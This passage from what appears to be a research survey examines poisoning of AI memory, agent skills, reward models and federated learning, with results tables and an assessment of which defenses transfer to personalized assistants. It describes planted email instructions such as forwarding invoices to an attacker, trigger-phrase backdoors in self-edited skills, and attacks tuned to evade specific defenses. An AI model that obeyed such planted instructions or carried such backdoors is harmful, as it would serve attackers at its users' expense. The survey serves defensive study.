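Most assistants have no gate like CAPTURE's. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing memory systems by attaching one false instruction to a tool result and following the agent through later tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. The false instruction might be, for example, a claim in an email that the user wants a copy of every invoice sent to a certain address.

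The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna. For the last column, another language model repeatedly rewrote the instruction to work better against that memory system.

| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Retrieved it in later tasks | Followed it in later tasks | Followed it after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora (facts linked to original sessions) | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
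| Letta (layers, with a core memory that stays in view) | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti (a graph of relations) | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so their differences arose after storage. A-MEM searches stored notes from each session, and Memora can return the original session along with a fact, so both often return the attacker's wording. Graphiti also stores the full session but returns only short statements about how things are related, which can leave out the instruction. Mem0 loses some instructions earlier, when it reduces a session to facts.

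These agents started with empty memories. In another test, Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into each system and mixed tasks from all four areas. Letta then retrieved the instruction in 8% of later tasks, down from 56% without the conversations, and never followed it. A new user may therefore be an easier target than one with a long history, as in the earlier example of a corrupted starting weight. But a long history doesn't reliably protect users, since agents with Memora still followed the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

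Deleting the original entry also may not be enough to remove a false memory, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may save a record of having done so, which then looks like an established habit. With the rewritten instructions, 63% of the tasks in which A-MEM retrieved the poison involved these later copies.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same language model, using a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. Hermes stored the planted content in 67% of cases, and 65% of the stored items affected a later session. The figures for OpenClaw were 34% and 17%. Averaged over the types of attack, about 43% succeeded at both stages on Hermes and about 5% on OpenClaw.

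Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to two policies. Hermes has broader instructions about what to save, and it loads its saved memory automatically at the start of each session. OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The policies that make Hermes vulnerable also help it remember useful things, so switching to OpenClaw's policies would make it remember fewer of them. The study did not measure this loss.

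OpenClaw's caution helped most against plausible statements that contained no command. It stored 8% of one such type, while Hermes stored 65%. These statements are also the hardest to detect. PromptArmor, the best of four tools for finding hidden instructions, flagged 84% of attacks with recognizable patterns but only 43% of those without them. A false preference can be an ordinary sentence about what someone likes, with few patterns for such a tool to recognize.

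OpenClaw did worse when the attack came through the user's own prompt. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, gave it direct commands to alter its long-term memory, and 60% to 72% succeeded without a defense. The best defense lowered this to between 17% and 20%. Wang, Xu and colleagues used older language models than Dash and colleagues did, which may partly explain the difference in results.

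### Stricter rules for saving and retrieving

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) planted false information in emails and calendar invitations, such as a colleague's supposed new address. Across five memory systems and four language models, agents stored it about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The 60% figure is much higher than what Yang and colleagues found in *MemoryDojo*, partly because each test here used a request that matched the false memory, while *MemoryDojo* counted every later task.

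Torres and colleagues then tested three policies for saving memories, alone and with a screen that checks each memory again before the agent uses it. The most lenient policy asks a language model only whether a memory might be useful, and it let most attacks through. The middle policy also calculates a danger score,

danger = type × (1 − source),

and rejects a memory if the score is 0.6 or more. The type is 0 for a fact, 0.5 for a preference and 1 for an instruction. The source is 1 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 if unknown.

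| Memory | Danger score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an untrusted email | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | Rejected |
| Preference in an untrusted email | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | Passes |
| Preference from an unknown source | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Passes |

If the language model scores preferences as intended, every preference passes the danger check, wherever it comes from. The policy can still reject a preference as useless or unreliable, but an attacker could get an instruction past the danger check by presenting it as something the user likes.

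The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist and a second language model that checks the first one's scores for signs of manipulation. Together with the retrieval screen, it lowered the attack success rate to below 12% on three of the language models and to 20% on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The agents' performance on ordinary work barely changed.

That ordinary work consisted of recalling meetings, deadlines and contacts and completing tasks with them. It did not test how well the agents learned their users' tastes. The checklist gives its worst danger rating to memories that could change the agent's behavior, but genuine preferences are supposed to change it. The policy might therefore impair a personalized assistant much more than these tests suggest. Torres and colleagues also did not test the policy against an attacker who knew the rules.

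### Feedback that rewrites an agent's instructions

Some agents keep a file of written instructions, called a skill, and revise it in response to feedback. In the SkillOpt method, a language model attempts tasks and a program compares its answers with reference answers. Another model suggests edits based on the failures. The system adopts the edited skill if it scores higher on separate validation tasks. This feedback changes only the text that the model reads, unlike the thumbs-up votes that change a model's weights.

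Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, tested an attacker who can contribute tasks and reference answers but can't edit the skill. They used 400 quiz questions for training, and in 30% of them they added a trigger and replaced the correct answer with a phrase the attacker chose. In all three runs, the system wrote itself a rule to give that phrase whenever the trigger appeared. The finished skills gave the phrase on all 200 test questions with the trigger and on none of the 200 without it.

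The poisoning hardly reduced accuracy on clean questions. In the one run with a direct comparison, the poisoned skill answered 169 of 200 correctly, and a skill trained on honest feedback answered 171. Because the backdoor was a passage of text, the researchers could remove it by deleting the passage, which stopped the attack and left accuracy on clean questions unchanged.

The same attack failed on spreadsheet tasks, where none of the three runs kept an exact rule. The model that suggests edits had instructions to avoid details specific to one task, such as cell addresses, so it left out the details the attacker needed. When Koh and colleagues relaxed that instruction, a limit on the number of edits per round still removed the rule in two of three runs. Neither the instruction nor the limit was designed as a defense, and both can discard useful rules.

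The validation step offers less protection than it seems to, because SkillOpt accepts or rejects edits as a group. In one test, the backdoor rule alone left the validation score at 0.17. A useful edit raised the score to 0.37, and both edits together scored 0.38, so the backdoor rule passed validation with the useful edit. Koh and colleagues suggest testing the skill with each edit left out in turn and recording which feedback led to each edit, but they have not tried either defense.

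They also did not test user feedback. An assistant that revised its instructions after each correction or thumbs-down might turn false feedback into a lasting rule in the same way.

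## What the cases share, and which defenses carry over

None of the nine cases involved an attack on a reward model with separate weights for each user, but they suggest what would make such an attack succeed. Most of the defenses depend on an assumption that held where researchers tested them but may not hold for a personalized model.

### What decided whether an attack worked

Attackers did best where honest users had no opportunity to contradict them. Rando and Tramèr's secret word appeared in no honest comparison, so about 210 false comparisons were enough to mislead the reward model. The user with a thumbs-up button had to get the model to write a false claim before rewarding it, and the claim rarely appeared in ordinary conversation afterward. Attackers with more freedom over what to write generally needed less poison. But Wu and colleagues, who controlled only the labels, succeeded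 by flipping 0.3% of them because they chose pairs that resembled their target.

This helps explain why some studies find that the number of poisoned examples matters and others find that their share does. The effect seems to depend on what share of the data bearing on the same question is false. If no clean example contains a trigger, that share is 100% however much clean data the developer adds, so only the number appears to matter. For Ana's personal weights, the relevant data is mostly her own comparisons, however many users the company has. *Homeopathic Learning* reports an exception, in which adding clean examples made the poison stronger.

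| Case | Honest data that could outweigh the poison | Whom one false signal can affect | What adaptation achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake recommender profiles | Other ratings of the promoted item | Users with similar histories | Harder to detect, but less promotion |
| Backdoors in personalized federated learning | Almost none, since honest data lack the trigger | Every client | Got past Multi-Krum |
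| Malicious participants in federated systems | Updates on the same items or topics | A group or everyone | Untested against Safe-FedLLM |
| Dishonest annotators | None for a secret word, some for a natural trigger | Anyone whose prompt contains the trigger | Triggers that are hard to find |
| Chosen label flips | Comparisons of similar answers | Anyone who gets similar answers | Got past trimming |
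| One user's votes | Votes on the same topic | Everyone | Varied wording worked at least as well |
| Rigged AI rankings | Votes on closely ranked models | Every model's score | Some normal votes hid most accounts |
| Strategic labelers | Other participants' comparisons | All participants | Lies that look like sincere tastes |
| False memories | The user's own history | One user | Rewording more than doubled success against CAPTURE |

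The more people a feedback signal affects, the more honest data an attacker usually has to outweigh. An attacker with access to one person's account or memory has little honest data to outweigh but affects only that person. Attacks that use narrow topics or natural triggers are dangerous because they avoid this trade-off. They poison a shared model, but few honest users provide data that could counteract them.

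Tests against attackers who don't know about a defense are a poor measure of its strength. Multi-Krum looked like the best defense against BapFL until Ye and colleagues adapted the attack to it, raising the attack's success rate to 71%.

### Unusual tastes look like attacks

Many defenses flag contributions that differ from the rest. But in a personalized system, honest users are expected to differ, and an attacker can imitate the ones who differ most.

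Suppose a system has 100 users and learns a weight for how much each of them likes short answers. Eighty-seven like them and have a weight of 1. Eight honestly dislike them and have a weight of −1. The other five are fake accounts whose owner wants new users to get longer answers. The system starts new users at the average weight, which would be (87 − 8) / 95 = 0.83 without the fakes. The table shows the starting weight when the fake accounts imitate the honest minority and when they exaggerate their dislike of short answers.

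| How the system combines the weights | Fakes at −1 | Fakes at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Limit each weight to between −1 and 1, then average | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Remove everyone who dislikes short answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Take the median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 5 from each end | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 13 from each end | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the fakes imitate the minority, the attack moves the average by 0.09. Removing everyone who dislikes short answers moves it by 0.17 in the other direction, so the defense does almost twice as much damage as the attack and eliminates the influence of the eight honest people. The median has the same effect. The trimmed mean comes very close to the right answer, but only because the operator guessed the number of fakes exactly, and preparing for 13 fakes would eliminate the minority's influence.

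Limiting each weight removes everything the attacker gained by exaggerating, but it doesn't undo the damage from imitation. No one has to decide which accounts are fake to apply the limit.

A better detector wouldn't solve this if it used only the ratings. When fake accounts answer exactly as the minority does, a rule that rejects four of the five fakes will on average also reject 6.4 of the eight honest people in the minority. Hossain and colleagues proved this limit for stored preferences when the two kinds of statement have identical statistics. Even if a detector could partly tell the groups apart, flagging 80% of the fakes, half the minority and 5% of the majority, about two-thirds of the accounts it flagged would be honest.

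An and Du point out that ordinary preference training can remove rare but important preferences even without an attacker. They also list as an open problem how to test voting systems against coalitions of realistic size and knowledge. In the example, the defense erased the minority because it was tuned for a coalition that was too large.

### Robust aggregation among real hospitals

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured how much influence honest participants lose under robust aggregation. The study compared eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each already divided among four to six hospitals or regions. In some runs, the server guarded against an attacker even though there was none.

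The robust rules reduced the influence of the center with the most unusual updates, whether it was large or small. On the heart disease data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 training patients. The rules gave it between 49% and 66% of the influence it would have had if all four hospitals counted equally. On images of skin lesions, it was the largest center, and the median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share.

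Results sometimes improved with less influence. The median raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8% on the heart data, but it lowered average accuracy across lesion types from 49.6% to 44.3% on the skin images.

Weighting the median by the amount of data created another problem. The largest skin center had 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median always fell on that center's update, and the other five had almost no influence. Accuracy at one of them fell to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. A preference model could fail in the same way if a group of like-minded users supplied more than half of all comparisons and the operator took a median over comparisons.

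Malkani also trained models without each hospital in turn, which shows what an honest participant would lose if a defense wrongly excluded it. Accuracy on the excluded hospital's patients fell by up to 34 percentage points on the heart data and up to 42 on the skin images.

Robust aggregation rules can make a careful attack more damaging. One simulated attacker kept its updates within a standard deviation of the honest average. On the heart data, the attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when the server used the median and by 0.3 points when it used a plain average. Differences between clients make such attackers harder to detect, and *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes another aggregation rule, identifies this as the main reason robust aggregation weakens when clients' data vary.

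Malkani considered centered clipping, which pulls distant updates closer to a reference point, the best compromise. Without an attacker, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with plain averaging on two datasets and raised it on the third. When the largest participant attacked, accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data and by 8.7 points on the breast cancer data, beyond the drop from losing that participant's honest data. Like the limit on weights in the example, centered clipping reduces the influence of extreme contributions without excluding anyone.

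These models predicted medical outcomes, which have right answers. The case against excluding atypical participants is stronger when a model learns preferences, because an unusual preference isn't an error.

### Checking who participates

If ratings can't separate imitators from an honest minority, an operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on taste, such as who is behind each account. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared identity checks with defenses based only on the content of model updates.

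They divided the records of about 546,000 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a shared model to predict which patients would die in the hospital. After ten of 50 rounds, an attacker added 2, 5, 10 or 15 fake hospitals. The fakes used one of three strategies:

- all send the same random update
- add separate random noise to that update, so that the fakes look less alike
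- train on real patient records with the outcomes reversed

Success was measured by AUC, the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With plain averaging, the model scored about 0.87 with no attack and 0.57 with five identical fakes. The table shows how the defenses did in harder cases.

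| Defense | 10 identical fakes | 5 fakes with reversed outcomes | 10 fakes with reversed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | Below 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Norm clipping | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity check, then plain averaging | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The median and Krum worked while fakes were a minority of the participants and failed once fakes made up half. The researchers also gave these rules an unrealistic advantage by configuring them with the true number of fakes, as far as each rule allowed.

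Norm clipping capped each update's length at that round's median. This worked against ten identical fakes, whose random updates were much longer than honest ones. With 15 fakes, the median length was that of a fake update, and the AUC fell to 0.44. Clipping also did no better than plain averaging against five fakes that trained on reversed outcomes, because their updates had ordinary lengths.

FoolsGold, which penalizes similar updates, gave no weight to fake participants that sent identical updates, even when they made up 60% of the participants. But when five fakes added enough noise to their updates, those updates became less alike than the ones from the honest hospitals, which were all learning from similar patients. FoolsGold then treated the honest hospitals as colluding attackers. Within 16 rounds of the attack's start, the five fakes had all the weight, and the AUC fell to 0.46.

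The most effective amount of noise for the attacker depended on the defense. With ten fakes, a little noise still ruined the median but had no effect on FoolsGold. More noise defeated FoolsGold but lowered the median's AUC only to 0.79. An attacker who knows which defense is in use can adjust the noise to suit it.

The identity check accepts updates only from hospitals with a digital credential, which a licensing board or similar authority issues to each real hospital. During training, it rejected all 15,785 submissions from fake participants, regardless of content. Tertulino and colleagues keep the list of credentials on a blockchain so that every hospital can inspect it. They acknowledge that ordinary certificates would exclude fakes just as well, with almost no overhead, if the hospitals trust whoever runs the server.

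The identity check can't stop a real hospital from cheating. When the largest hospital reversed its own outcomes, the average AUC fell to 0.75, and when the two largest did so, it fell to 0.41. Using the median after the identity check kept it at 0.89 in both cases, since one or two dishonest hospitals among ten are a small minority. The median needs most participants to be honest, and the check protects that majority by keeping out fake ones.

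Most of the failures above were large, but the data for all ten hospitals came from one hospital system's records, and each condition had only three to five runs. The fakes also were not designed to plant a backdoor or target a group of patients.

FoolsGold's assumption fits personalized preference models poorly, because people who share an unusual taste send similar signals without coordinating, and the rule could mistake them for one attacker. Identity checks carry over better because they don't depend on taste, but a chatbot company has no licensing board that can confirm a user is real. It can make accounts harder to get by requiring a phone number or payment, though this would also keep some honest people out.

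Capping each account's contribution makes the cost of getting accounts matter more. If a company counts at most five votes per account toward a shared model, an attacker who wants 100 votes to count needs 20 accounts instead of one. The company can still use all of a person's votes to fit that person's own weights, so the cap takes little away from personalization. Neither the cap nor the cost of accounts helps against someone who breaks into the victim's account, or against a strategic labeler.

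### Trimming and trusted reference data

Trim-K, a defense from Yang and colleagues, discards the most influential comparisons. Its guarantee is much weaker when there is little data. In the log-linear model, if no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, discarding K of N comparisons can change the average gradient by at most 4βK / N. With K = 3, this limit is 0.0002β for 60,000 comparisons and 0.4β, or 2,000 times larger, for a new user with 30.

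The guarantee for the finished model also requires the remaining comparisons to cover every direction in which training can move the weights. A small personal record may not meet this condition, especially after trimming. The method suits a large shared dataset better, but even there it did worse than ordinary training when BMP-A chose the flips.

Another approach compares contributions with data the operator trusts. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes defenses in which the server uses an evaluation dataset to decide how much weight to give each client. In FLTrust, the best-known example, the server trains on a small clean dataset and ignores client updates that point away from its own. Tertulino and colleagues note that FLTrust can tolerate a majority of malicious clients, but that a hospital network would have to give its server representative patient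 data, which such networks are designed to avoid.

For preferences, it is hard to decide what counts as clean data. If the people who supply the trusted data mostly like short answers, updates from the eight users who dislike them may point the other way and get no weight. Trusted data make more sense for qualities on which users shouldn't be able to outvote the operator, such as safety and factual accuracy. For a personal taste, only the user is a reliable reference, which is why the clarifying questions in CAPTURE are useful. An operator can ask Ana, for example, whether she still prefers short answers.

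### Recording sources and separating personal parameters

Provenance filters depend on attackers being unable to use the same channel as the user, which is why pasted text often got past the filter in CAPTURE's tests. The filters carry over to assistants that store preferences as text, since these assistants read many documents the user didn't write. They are less useful for votes and comparisons, which nearly all arrive through the same buttons. For this kind of feedback, a record of which account supplied each vote mainly helps the operator remove false votes before retraining.

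Quarantine delays the use of feedback until there is more evidence, which would leave a new user with an impersonal assistant in the meantime. A personalized model can avoid this by using Ana's answers immediately for her own weights and waiting several weeks before using them to train the shared features. If her account turns out to be fake during that time, the false answers will have affected only that account. No study among the nine cases tested this arrangement.

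Keeping personal parameters separate protects other users only as long as the shared part of the model isn't poisoned. If the operator freezes the shared features, this protection doesn't depend on assumptions about what attackers' answers look like, so it doesn't harm people with unusual tastes.

If users' feedback does train the shared part, separation protects much less. BapFL's success against private classifiers suggests this, as does the tiny effect of personal weights in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues. Separation gives no protection to a victim whose own account or memory the attacker can reach.

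### Proving a limit on the damage

Some defenses have a mathematical limit on what any attacker can do, including one who adapts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* calculates such limits for models that keep learning from feedback. It assumes each new piece of data comes from an attacker with probability q, and that the attacker can watch the whole training process and choose any poison within a permitted range.

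Let θ be the model's current weights and θ′ the weights after the next update. The researchers choose a function V of the weights and find the largest possible value, over all weights and all permitted poison, of

damage(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ),

where E is the average over the next piece of data. They prove that the attacker's long-run average damage can't exceed this value. The reason is that V behaves like a bank balance. A step that does more damage than the limit would have to lower V by at least the difference, and V can't keep falling forever. Over many steps the changes in V nearly cancel out, so the average damage stays within the limit.

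For example, suppose a weight for brevity starts near 0.5 and moves a fraction η of the way toward each new answer z. Honest answers average 0.5, every answer must lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker wants to lower the weight, so the damage is 0.5 − w. With V(w) = −w / η, the current weight cancels and the expression becomes

q · (0.5 − z).

The worst permitted answer is z = −1, which makes the limit 1.5q. If 5% of answers are poisoned, the attacker can lower the weight by at most 0.075 on average. Because w cancels out, this attacker gains nothing by watching the model. The limit depends on two things an operator can control, the share of answers that attackers supply and how extreme an answer can be.

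Realistic models need a more complicated V, which a computer finds by solving an optimization problem. The researchers did this for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They also used the calculated limits on damage to choose a model's learning rate and the strength of its penalty on large weights, seeking both good ordinary performance and a low limit. In tests on images with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, three kinds of simulated attack always did less damage than the calculated limit.

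They then applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each prompt and answer into a list of features, which they reduced to the 30 directions with the most variation. A linear reward model learned weights on those features from one rating at a time. For both helpfulness and correctness, the model was vulnerable to simulated attacks under settings with a high calculated limit and more robust when the limit was low.

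The personal weights in the reward-feature model are also linear, so the method might extend to them if φ stays frozen, but three of its assumptions fit this case poorly. It treats honest data as coming from one unchanging source, but people's tastes change. Its limit applies to the long run, and a new user may give only thirty answers. It also needs q to be small, but an attacker inside Ana's account might supply half of her answers. That would raise the limit in the example to 0.75, enough to reverse her apparent taste.

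*User-level differential privacy* offers a different kind of guarantee. It requires that training give nearly the same range of results whether or not any one user's entire record is in the data. Formally, for any set of possible models,

P(a model in the set, with the user) ≤ e^ε · P(a model in the set, without the user) + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each user's contribution and adding random noise during training. The weaker record-level version covers one rating at a time, so it gives much less protection against an account with hundreds of ratings.

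The same inequality limits poisoning, with the factor becoming e^(kε) for k fake accounts. Suppose training without an attacker has a 1% chance of producing a model that favors a certain brand. With ε = 0.1, and leaving out the small δ terms, one fake account can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%, and five to at most about 1.6%. For 50 accounts the formula gives 148%, which is no limit. Differential privacy therefore works best together with measures that make accounts expensive. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* likewise credits it with statistical guarantees only in some limited poisoning settings.

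The formula applies equally to fake and honest users, so the guarantee that limits how much a few attackers can change the shared model also limits how much a small minority of honest users can change it. For example, if a shared model trained without data from the eight people who dislike short answers would serve them only 1% of the time, adding their data can raise this to at most 2.2%.

The guarantee also can't cover a user's own weights in the same way, because her answers are supposed to change them. An operator could apply the guarantee to the shared features and then fit personal weights without noise. This would let the minority express some tastes the shared model had missed, but only if the shared features can represent those tastes. The closest test among the nine cases was ALIBI's label noise, which weakened some attacks but not others.

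### Looking inside the reward model

An operator can also look for signs of poisoning in what a reward model has learned. *SAFER* does this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can often tell what a feature responds to, which is rarely possible with the original activity.

The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They looked for features that were much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and had GPT-4o judge whether each was about safety. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o on more than 80% of the features in a random sample. This process left 32 safety features, including one that responded to explicit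 or discriminatory content.

*SAFER* then measures how strongly each answer activates the safe features relative to the unsafe ones. It scores each comparison by how much higher the chosen answer is on this measure than the rejected one. A low score suggests that the label may be wrong. The table shows how the larger model's results changed on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers.

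| Change to the training data | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Flip 5% of labels at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Flip the 5% with the highest safety scores | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Remove 4% at random | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Remove the 4% with the lowest safety scores | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Remove the 10% with the lowest safety scores | 95.8 | 91.3 |

In these results, the method works better for attack than for defense. Targeted flips lowered the model's safety score by nearly 20 points without lowering its chat score, while targeted removal gained less than two points. Removing 10% of the data helped less than removing 4%, probably because, as the researchers explain, heavier removal also discards rare but informative cases.

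They cleaned only the original dataset, so they didn't test whether the method finds planted labels. It should find the ones from their own attack, because flipping a label reverses the sign of the comparison's score. The pairs with the highest scores would then have the lowest, so the filter would remove them first. An attacker who knew this could flip comparisons that barely involve safety.

An audit of this kind needs a standard for what the model should prefer, which exists for safety but not for taste. If someone's labels favor long answers, an operator can't tell from the model's internal features whether that person likes long answers or is lying. The method could be more useful for examining the shared features of a personalized model. For example, an operator might find that a feature for brevity also responds to a brand name, which would be suspicious whatever anyone's tastes are.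 *SAFER* studied only shared reward models, so this use remains untested.

### Which defenses carry over

The verdicts below concern models that adapt to individual users, and all of them involve some inference from other systems.

| Defense | Assumption | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account costs, identity checks and contribution caps | One attacker can't cheaply control many accounts | Tertulino and colleagues: the check excluded every fake hospital but not real ones that cheated | Carries over to the shared part; no help if the attacker uses the victim's account |
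| Outlier detection | Honest users resemble one another more than attackers resemble them | The example with 100 users; detectors of fake profiles also flag unusual people | Carries over badly; safer as a reason to investigate than as a reason to exclude |
| Robust aggregation | Honest participants are a majority and similar enough | Malkani: rules reduced the influence of atypical hospitals, but centered clipping did so with little loss of accuracy | Partly carries over; limiting influence is safer than rejecting contributions |
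| Trimming | The operator knows the maximum number of flips and has data to spare | Yang and colleagues: good against flips of high-impact pairs, worse than no trimming against BMP-A | Unreliable for shared data and unsuitable for short personal records |
| Trusted reference data | The operator knows what correct data look like | FLTrust tolerates a malicious majority; Safe-FedLLM worked when its examples matched the attack | Carries over for safety and facts; for tastes, the operator has to ask the user |
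| Provenance and quarantine | Attackers use different channels from users, and the system can wait | CAPTURE's tests: good against outside content, weaker against pasted text | Carries over well to text memories; delaying only the shared use of votes is promising but untested |
| Isolation of personal parameters | Other users' feedback can't change the shared part | Follows from the design if shared features are frozen; BapFL got past private layers when they weren't | Carries over, and doesn't penalize unusual tastes, but doesn't protect a compromised account |
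| Certified robustness | Attackers supply a small, fixed share of the data, and tastes don't change | *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*: tested on HelpSteer with a linear shared reward model | Could extend to linear personal weights, but says little about new users |
| User-level differential privacy | The attacker has few accounts | A mathematical guarantee, with little direct testing on preference models | Useful for the shared part, but limits honest minorities as much as attackers |
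| Auditing internal features | The operator knows what the model should prefer | *SAFER*: removing 4% of comparisons improved safety slightly | Can find labels that conflict with a safety standard, but not false tastes |
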